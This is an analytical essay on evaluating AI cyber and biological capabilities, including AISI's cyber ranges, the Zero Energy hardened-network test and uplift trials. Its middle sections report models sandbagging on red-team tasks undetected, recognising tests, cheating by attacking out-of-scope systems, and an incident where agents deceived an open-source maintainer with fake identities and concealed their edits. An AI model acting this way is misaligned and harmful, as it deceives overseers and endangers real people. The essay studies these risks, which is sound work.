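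The inference from failure holds only if the test draws out everything the model can do and the range includes the entry points a real target would have. A real company has employees who open attachments and suppliers whose software it installs. If a range has neither, a model that finds no flaw in the simulated servers might still be able to trick a real employee into revealing a password. Real networks could then be easier to enter than the range, despite their defences.

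### Cooling Tower

AISI's other range in the April evaluation, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a power station or a water works. The attack has seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. The model got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary office technology, so AISI cautioned against concluding that industrial systems were still beyond AI attackers. GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower either.

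In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had solved it. AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | not solved |
| GPT-5.5, first evaluation | 2 of 10 | not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
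| GPT-5.5, May update | 3 of 10 | not reported |

The null result had lasted about a month. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always need a new model release. A failure is therefore evidence about the checkpoint tested, and weaker evidence about later versions sold under the same name.

Some of the improvement may be luck. With ten attempts each, two equally good checkpoints would differ by as much as 3 and 6 successes about 37% of the time. Either way, the April failure was unreliable evidence, because it was out of date within weeks if the newer checkpoint was better and partly bad luck if it wasn't.

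### Attacks on real products

AISI planted the weaknesses in these ranges. Irregular, the private evaluator, instead tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware in a suite called FrontierCyber. The model gets a security objective that the evaluators can verify, such as running its own code on the target, and has to work out how to achieve it, which sometimes requires discovering a zero-day. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

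| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and below the top tier they were not very accurate. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. This makes the zero at the bottom of the table difficult to interpret. Irregular doesn't report the number of Elite challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply about 30 at most, and 30 failures in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%.

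Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Readers looking for reassurance will probably quote only the second finding, which is weaker than it looks.

Irregular does not define "fully hardened". Up-to-date software evidently isn't enough to qualify. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the latest release of a widely used database system and exploited it to run its own code on the server. It also found a way for an app on a modern, fully updated phone to alter or delete text messages that the app had permission only to read. A firm that installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed to both. A firewall, another basic defence, might have helped protect the database by denying outsiders the network access that the attack requires.

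In the browser case, GPT-6 Astra exploited a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which confines malicious code to a small part of the machine, and it points out that a complete attack would also need a way out of the sandbox. The result shows that one layer failed, but it is not evidence that the sandbox would have held.

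Irregular did not measure how many organisations have fully hardened systems, and its conclusion describes only one set of tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that in every completed run the same model broke into a different target, a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones.

The evasion score may be Irregular's most relevant result for existing controls. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 short tasks in three areas: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in the first two areas, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, and the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks, since it averaged 100% in the other areas.

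This is some evidence that the ability to avoid detection grows more slowly than the ability to compromise systems, which would help firms that monitor their networks. But it comes from a handful of tasks and two models from one developer. A firm that faces many attackers also has a serious problem if each one goes unnoticed half the time.

### Whether the tests draw out full ability

Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may use, partly to save money and partly to keep results comparable across years. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates how quickly capabilities are growing, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. A cap can also create a null result. Of the six tasks in AISI's suite that would take a human expert eight hours or more, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap and all six on every attempt without it.

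The ranges have a much larger budget of 100 million tokens, but even that is too small to show the limit of current models. Mythos Preview was still making progress when its tokens ran out. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power produced roughly the same further gain, with no observed plateau. A criminal gang may not be able to afford another tenfold increase, but a state could. In July, AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

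AISI also uses a simple scaffold, the software around a model that passes it tools and instructions, and says a stronger one would raise scores. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, after additional training and with help from human experts. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so Slater has an interest in saying so. But a well-funded attacker would do this kind of training and expert work, and an evaluator with a few weeks before a model's release may not have time for it. Slater also doubted that success in such tests shows much, saying that evaluators were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

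A model may also hold back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some safety-research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

A model can behave differently in a test only if it can tell that it is being tested, and there are signs that models often can. In April, AISI described putting an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw inside a closed test environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators.

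Recognising a test does not always make a model try less hard. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created a cyber test in simulation and found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, gave invalid grounds for thinking so, and attacked them. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. For measuring capability, a model that attacks too freely in tests is less of a problem than one that holds back, because its failures are more likely to reflect a real lack of capability. But an evaluator who sees only a failed run can't easily tell which kind of model produced it.

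### Prohibited shortcuts

Models can also succeed at a test by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not part of the test and probed the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. All five models AISI examined cheated in some runs without being prompted. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that flagged the attempts may have missed some.

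Asking the models did not help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning for 87% of the actions in question. AISI therefore reads the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheat has got into the results. It says cheating did significantly affect an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research non-profit. NIST, the American standards agency, advises evaluators to close loopholes in their tasks, state the rules clearly in the prompt and publish how they review transcripts.

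Cheating mostly inflates scores, but it can also make null results harder to interpret. If an evaluator discards a run because the model looked up the answer, nobody learns whether it could have found the flaw unaided. A criminal would not care whether the model had help, and an attack on a machine is real even if it breaks the rules of the test.

One such attempt was a small, accidental test of AISI's own defences. A configuration error had left a task with no solution, and the model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if the systems had been less securely built.

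### The July incident and the loss of open internet access

On 28 July, a week after AISI published those findings, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AISI had been comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

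In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

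AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. The access was meant to let them download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem unsolvable within its scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the necessary instructions.

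The incident gives us less confidence in conclusions drawn from an agent's failure on a cyber range. When the agent got stuck on a technical problem, it went looking for people to deceive. An evaluator who had sealed off the range and recorded only whether the agent reached the flag would have recorded a failure and missed the agent's willingness to attack through a supplier.

It is also a rare observation of a frontier model, with its safeguards off, facing real-world defences. A human reviewer stopped the malicious code, a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment, and general network monitoring exposed the operation. None of these is among the five controls of Cyber Essentials. AISI still advised organisations that standard cyber hygiene was the most effective response, and told them to be careful when checking code from outside. It also wrote that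 the attempts often failed by a narrow margin, which depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter controls on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Evaluators now have to justify it each time.

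Running the tests without internet access makes them safer but somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker can download a tool or look up a flaw disclosed yesterday. If a model fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or only the tool, so the failure is weaker evidence of inability than it would have been in June. Success is more impressive than before. The change in access also makes scores from the two periods hard to compare. AISI hopes that finer controls over what agents can reach will preserve most of the realism.

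Other evaluators also have to choose between realistic and isolated tests. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) describes security firms arguing that nobody can measure what a model can do without realistic conditions, which conflicts with the long tradition of isolating test environments to prevent collateral damage. Accidents can happen even with a made-up target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but a handful went outside it.

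AISI has also tested models in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so nothing the tested models did could reach a real system. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. This method is a safe way to learn what a model will try. But because a language model generates the response to each attack, the results are not evidence of whether a real firewall or code reviewer would have stopped it.

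## Cyber tests with defences switched on

To find out whether defences stop a capable model, evaluators need a target that somebody has tried to defend. In 2026 AISI built Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the model to find, so a model could get in only by finding a weakness the builders had missed.

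### The network and the task

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a summary of the technical report, describes defences that go well beyond those of AISI's older ranges. The company manages its accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for deciding who may log in to which machine. It has three separate directories, known as forests, one each for the corporate network, management, and research and development. An intruder who takes over one forest does not automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary office computers. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection monitors individual machines for malicious activity.

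Zero Energy has separate Active Directory forests and a dedicated workstation for administrators. None of the five Cyber Essentials controls requires either, so in those two respects Zero Energy is better defended than a firm that meets only those controls.

Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the company's network, but no login credentials or internet access. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest, and to prove it by recovering the chief administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores). AISI gave no further guidance.

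| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | none | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI, the range was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a route on its own, and both Astra models did. In their experiments, the models combined what they had learned from different systems and used knowledge of cryptography and of how operating systems and network protocols work internally.

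GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, so the range was evidently not too easy, though AISI allows that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI did not set out to show that its own network was weak. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Most claims that existing defences suffice rest on the judgement of security experts. Here experts designed the defences and other experts reviewed them, but the people in charge still overestimated how long the defences would last.

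### What 12 successes establish

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, by the same arithmetic that gives an upper bound of 22% after 12 failures. So the model can reliably take over this network under these conditions.

But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so the sample size for a claim about other networks is one. If only 5% of networks defended to this standard contained a route the model could find, AISI would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of building one of them. Although the test is strong evidence that the model can breach networks like this, it is therefore weak evidence about how many it would breach.

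The cost results are easier to generalise. At $168 a run, an attacker with $10,000 could afford about 60 attempts, on one network or on many. The price of skilled labour has always partly protected well-defended firms, since a gang that has to pay an expert for weeks of work will usually look for an easier target. Each success also cost about 60% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with the model before it, and took about a third of the time.

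Most headlines quoted 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, the figures from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly rejects this comparison, because building a test is a different task from passing it. A fair comparison would need results from human attackers on the same network, which AISI did not report.

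### Which way each caveat pushes

AISI listed many limitations of its test. Some of the conditions helped the attacker and others held it back, but these effects don't cancel out, and the test is still informative. How much each condition matters depends on the claim being tested.

The test overstates what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI's safeguards were switched off. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted fewer restrictions. Switching the safeguards off does not bias the conclusion about the network's own defences.

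It is hard to say how much the safeguards would have changed the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. A complete attack takes many requests, so frequent refusals could stall it, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. The refusal rate therefore can't be converted into a probability that an attack on Zero Energy would have failed.

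**The router.** A mistake in the configuration of the range's router let the models disguise their connections as traffic from inside the company. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face outwards. AISI says they effectively started from a position of assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. This clearly made the attack easier, and it changes what the test measured. The chance of a complete attack from outside is

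chance of gaining a foothold × chance of takeover from that foothold

and Zero Energy mostly tells us about the second factor. If a firm's outer defences gave an attacker only a 10% chance of a foothold, a certain takeover from there would mean a 10% chance overall. Repeated attempts would raise it. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

This should give defenders only limited comfort. NCSC New Zealand had already told network defenders in June to assume that intruders would get in, and defences inside a network exist for that case. Experts had modelled the threats to this network and reviewed its design, but a configuration error still opened a way past the outer machines. Real companies make such errors too, usually with fewer experts checking.

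Endpoint protection ran automatically, but nobody watched the alerts, and no person or AI responded to them. A competent security team might have cut off some of the runs, particularly the slower ones. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which would give staff nearly two days to notice an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was under 15.5 hours, so an attack that began at 6 p.m. would be over before 9:30 the next morning.

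How much a defending team would have helped depends on whether it noticed the attack. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evasion tasks, which suggests that the model often leaves traces. But real teams miss traces. CISA (2024), the American government's cyber defence agency, described an exercise in which its own specialists attacked a federal organisation. They took over one part of the network but lacked the credentials to move from there into the Windows part. They got into the Windows part separately by phishing, found unsecured administrator credentials, and took full control of the domain. They then moved on to an outside organisation that trusted the first. The defenders detected none of this during the first phase of the exercise.

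The attackers in that exercise were people, and it took place before any of these models existed. So Zero Energy's lack of a security team makes it easier to attack than a well-monitored network, but perhaps not much easier than one whose security team is understaffed or looking in the wrong place. The lack of a team is hardly a limitation of the test for a firm that relies on Cyber Essentials alone, since that firm may have nobody monitoring its network either.

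Credential Guard is a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory. AISI turned it off because it did not work well on the range's simulated computers. The systems' patches also dated from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked. Both conditions favoured the attacker, and they are the most serious objection to using the result as evidence that basic defences are not enough, because installing updates promptly is one of those defences.

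Whether current patches would have protected the network depends on which flaws the models used. If vendors had fixed those flaws in September or October, an up-to-date network might have resisted the attack. If the models relied on flaws nobody had reported, or on how the network was set up, the missing patches made no difference. Irregular's tests on a database system and a phone showed that GPT-6 Astra can find new flaws in current software, but they don't establish that it needed one here.

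Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines. It has no cloud login service, no real employees and none of the forgotten old equipment that companies accumulate. A larger network gives an intruder more to search and more chances to get lost, but also more ways in. CISA's specialists used two things that Zero Energy lacks, an employee who could be tricked and credentials that somebody had left exposed.

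No human steered the attack, and the models could not look anything up on the internet. AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could each have improved the results. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test therefore understates what a skilled group could do with the same model. According to Thesis9, AISI wants readers to treat the results as a lower bound.

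GPT-6.2 Astra had already succeeded 12 times out of 12, so the extra help could not have raised the success rate on this network. It could have made the attack faster or cheaper, or let the model succeed on a harder network. The models only had to obtain one administrator's password hash. AISI did not test whether they could then stay hidden, steal the research or shut the company down. An intruder with that level of control has usually done the hard part, but that judgement is based on experience with human intruders.

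### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded the same day in a post by Peter Haigh. It thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that some UK enterprise networks could be compromised by an attack of this kind. It did not treat the result as proof that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Anyone working from a single test network could not infer much more than this. The finding is hard to act on because the NCSC did not estimate what proportion of enterprise networks are vulnerable. If 2% are, the country has a serious but manageable problem, whereas 60% would call for emergency measures. Estimating the proportion would require trying the attack on a sample of real networks, or on many simulated ones that differ in the ways real ones do.

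fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* summarises the NCSC's post as saying that an organisation's analysis of its cyber risk is probably out of date if it was done in 2025 or earlier. The recommended measures are not new, but the NCSC wants organisations to take them faster. This is more precise than most official advice of the year because it gives boards a cutoff date for old analyses. An analysis from 2025 predates every model that has completed one of AISI's simulated corporate attacks. By the same reasoning, an analysis from August 2026 would also be out of date, because it could have drawn on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Zero Energy stopped, but not on the two models that got through.

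The response is also in some tension with what the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said four weeks earlier. Launching the NCSC's annual report on 3 November, Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne said the risk had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far greater scale. If that were the whole danger, an organisation could deal with it by fixing its known weaknesses.

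Nobody had knowingly left a weakness in Zero Energy as a way in, and the Astra models devised new techniques to get through it. Horne may well have been right about the attacks organisations were facing in November. But his explanation is now a weaker argument that familiar defences will keep working, because clearing a backlog of known problems does not close a route that the network's owner has never noticed.

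### Which reading of the advice survives

AISI's test does not refute reading (a), that the basics are the best measure available, because AISI did not compare them with any alternative. The NCSC still recommends them. The test also does not test reading (b), that organisations with the basics fare better than those without them, because AISI did not attack an undefended version of Zero Energy.

Reading (c), that risk stays tolerable once the basics are in place, is poorly supported. At a firm with Zero Energy's defences, where patches are a few months old and nobody watches the alerts, the evidence suggests that takeover is the normal outcome once an attacker with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, free of safeguards, can reach the internal network. No board would accept that as tolerable. A defender of (c) could argue that few attackers have such a model or will get that far. That may be true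 at present, but the argument then depends on OpenAI's restrictions and the scarcity of capable attackers as well as the firm's existing controls.

The same reply undermines (d), the view that the model needs no further restriction. If firms are safe mainly because OpenAI limits who can use the model for hacking, their safety depends on restrictions that (d) says are unnecessary. OpenAI evidently does not hold (d), since it offers the version with fewer refusals only to approved security users and continues to monitor them.

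A defender of (c) still has one good reply, which is that up-to-date patches, Credential Guard and an alert security team might together have stopped the attack. Zero Energy does not refute this, but it is a prediction, and anyone who makes it should be willing to test it.

### AI agents and human testers on a live network

Real networks have the users, clutter and defensive staff that Zero Energy lacks, and companies routinely pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses they find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested AI agents and ten human professionals on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. One of the agents was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built to coordinate several AI agents at once.

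ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals. It found nine valid weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were correct. Other agents did worse than most of the humans, although some used similar models. Much of ARTEMIS's advantage therefore came from the software around the model, which gives some support to AISI's warning that its own simple set-up understates what models can do. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals did and struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen. Its cheaper version cost about $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional.

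The trial took place before Mythos Preview or either Astra model came out, so its ranking of humans and machines is probably obsolete. It is still useful here because it tested a real university network with the defences the university actually used. An AI agent found real weaknesses behind those defences, but the professionals did too. The agent therefore added to the risk mainly by being cheaper and able to pursue many leads at once. Attackers might use such agents against universities that would not be worth a human attacker's time.

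The trial is much less informative about whether defences would have *stopped* an attack. The university's IT staff knew about the trial, and when their systems flagged an action they would normally have blocked, they approved it by hand. A real intruder might have been thrown out at any of those points. Matching a log of the approvals to the weaknesses each participant went on to find would show how many of the findings depended on them. The log would also show whether the agents set off more alarms than the humans.

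The trial was also short and small. Participants worked for up to 10 hours, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants for proper statistical comparison. With ten professionals, a ranking can easily depend on who happened to sign up.

### Adding a responder

Few tests include a defender that responds during the attack. Alias Robotics, a company that develops AI security agents, tested AI attackers against an automated defender that closed network ports and changed the rules during the attack. The company's paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, and that the defender stopped every attack in several "military-grade" configurations.

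The company sells this kind of technology, so it has a strong incentive to emphasise the zeros. Even so, the direction of the result is plausible. An attacker that spends hours mapping a network loses much of that work if the network changes. Fixed defences let a model keep experimenting until an attack works, which is roughly how the Astra models got through Zero Energy.

The spread from 0% to 55% is at least as important as the fall. The same kind of defender stopped every attack in one set-up and fewer than half in another, so the general claim that active defence works is nearly useless to a firm that does not know which set-up it resembles. Most organisations also do not have an AI that rewrites firewall rules during an attack. If that turns out to be what stops capable models, it is a reason to buy new defences and evidence against the claim that existing ones are enough.

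The larger gap is still the lack of human responders in these tests. A claim that existing defences suffice needs a test of a frontier model against a working security team if it relies on such a team.

### The same attack with each control on and off

None of these tests shows what any single control contributed. To learn that, evaluators would run the same attack on the same network twice, with the same model, budget and starting point, changing only whether the control is on. The control's contribution is *U* − *D*, where *U* and *D* now stand for the model's success rates with that one control off and on.

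For GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, *D* is zero in AISI's runs, but *U* is unknown. If Sol would also have failed with every defence switched off, its failures are no evidence that the defences work. If it would have succeeded, the defences stopped the best model OpenAI was selling in July, and evaluators could switch them off one at a time to find out which one was responsible. Sol is more useful for this test than GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeds with all of AISI's defences on, so removing one could not raise its success rate. Removing one could still shorten Astra's attack, though. A control that never stops the model but lengthens its attack from 5 hours to 15 may give a firm's security team time to answer an alert.

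Controls can also depend on one another. In this invented example, the figures are the share of attacks that succeed:

| | Nobody monitoring | Team monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Old patches | 100% | 90% |
| Current patches | 80% | 20% |

On the network with old patches, the monitoring team stops one attack in ten, because the model usually finishes before anyone looks. On the patched network, the model has to make many more attempts, each of which may set off an alarm, and the team cuts the success rate by 60 percentage points. An evaluator who tested monitoring only on the network with old patches would conclude that it was hardly worth paying for. An evaluator who tested patching without monitoring could just as easily undervalue patching, because on its own it looks like a modest improvement.

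Five controls that can each be on or off give 32 combinations. Testing each combination 12 times would take 384 runs and cost about $65,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. A cheaper plan would test the network with all five controls on, with all five off, and with each one off in turn. That would take 84 runs and cost about $14,000, but it would miss some of the ways in which the controls depend on one another. Failed runs may cost more than estimated here, because a model that never reaches its goal can keep going until it uses up its budget. Either total is small compared with the cost of five months of specialists' time to build the range.

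With twelve runs per combination, evaluators would detect only large effects. If the model succeeds in all 12 runs with a control off, it must fail in at least 5 of 12 runs with the control on for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even with about 60 runs on each side, evaluators would have only slightly better than even odds of detecting the effect of a control that stops one attack in ten.

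AISI could begin by testing current patches and Credential Guard, the two protections that Zero Energy lacked. It already has 12 runs with old patches and Credential Guard off. Another 36 runs would cover current patches alone, Credential Guard alone and both together, for about $6,000 in model use. Testing Credential Guard would also require physical computers or a different kind of simulation, which would probably cost more than the model use. If GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded every time, that would remove the best remaining objection to the December result. If it failed with both protections on, the NCSC could tell organisations which measures had stopped it.

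## Human trials in biology: whether lack of skill still holds novices back

In biology, the defence people rely on most is the difficulty of the work itself. Producing a dangerous pathogen takes hands-on skill, equipment, materials and time, and most people who read a description of the work still could not do it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA add a deliberate control by screening orders. The older argument for reassurance is that a lack of information never held attackers back, so a chatbot that supplies more of it changes little. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* noted in September 2026 that a fair number of scientists still think current measures are enough.

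History gives this view some support. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 involved a biological weapon, and their median death toll was zero. But the rarity of biological attacks does not on its own show what prevented more of them. Few attackers may have had the skill, or few may have wanted to use biological weapons at all.

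Specialists use the term tacit knowledge for the part of laboratory work that written instructions fail to convey. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term groups together very different skills. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, whereas diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

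Since so many people have the skills and attacks are still so rare, the risk is probably low largely because few people want to attack. But skill still matters because it limits how many of those few can act. Suppose one adult in a million wants to carry out a biological attack. There would be one such person among a million trained biologists and 100 among 100 million other adults. If a model gave a tenth of those 100 the skills they lacked, the number of capable attackers would rise from one to eleven.

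### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. To measure it, researchers randomly divide participants into two groups. Both can use the internet, but only one can use the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders who don't know who was in which group score the results. Researchers leave the barrier, lack of skill, in place and vary access to the AI, whereas the tests proposed for Zero Energy switch a defence on and off. The difference between the groups measures marginal risk, and the internet-only group's results show how strong the barrier is without the model.

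The task can be a written plan or physical work in a "wet lab", where people handle liquids and living cells. Written tasks are cheaper and safer, but they test only knowledge, which is the part of the barrier that a language model is most likely to weaken.

### RAND and OpenAI, January 2024

RAND's researchers formed 12 teams of three people to play malicious groups. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

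The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance 64% of the time. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the models raised scores by at least about 1.5 points, or some 40%.

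Who was on a team seemed to affect its score more than whether it had a model. An extra team of people skilled at getting round model safeguards produced the highest-scoring plan, although fewer experts graded it. Mouton and colleagues attributed the plan's biology score to the team's diligent reading of academic papers. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last, even though they had a model. With so few teams, such differences between them can easily hide a real effect of the AI.

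One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. The study's result therefore partly reflects model safeguards, and a version without them might have helped more. When RAND announced the results, it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state groups. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this might overstate the findings, since the study tested only the ability to write a plan.

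*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

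The trial compared the groups on several measures and tasks, and with many comparisons some will look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore set a stricter threshold for each one, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. Even without the stricter threshold, a trial with two groups of 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large enough to lift an average participant above about three quarters of the control group.

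The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards, which may explain part of their smaller gain. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift in access to information, and noted that information alone is not enough to create a threat. It also questioned its own statistical methods, because standard methods guard mainly against false positives, while a false negative could do far more harm when the danger is a biological weapon.

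### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Sixteen months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without waiting for a significant result from a laboratory. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections. Automated filters scan what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters.

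Anthropic's policy requires these protections if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, or if the company has not shown that the model is sufficiently far below it. Missing evidence of safety therefore counts in favour of protection. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. With Opus 4, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic technical education to develop such weapons.

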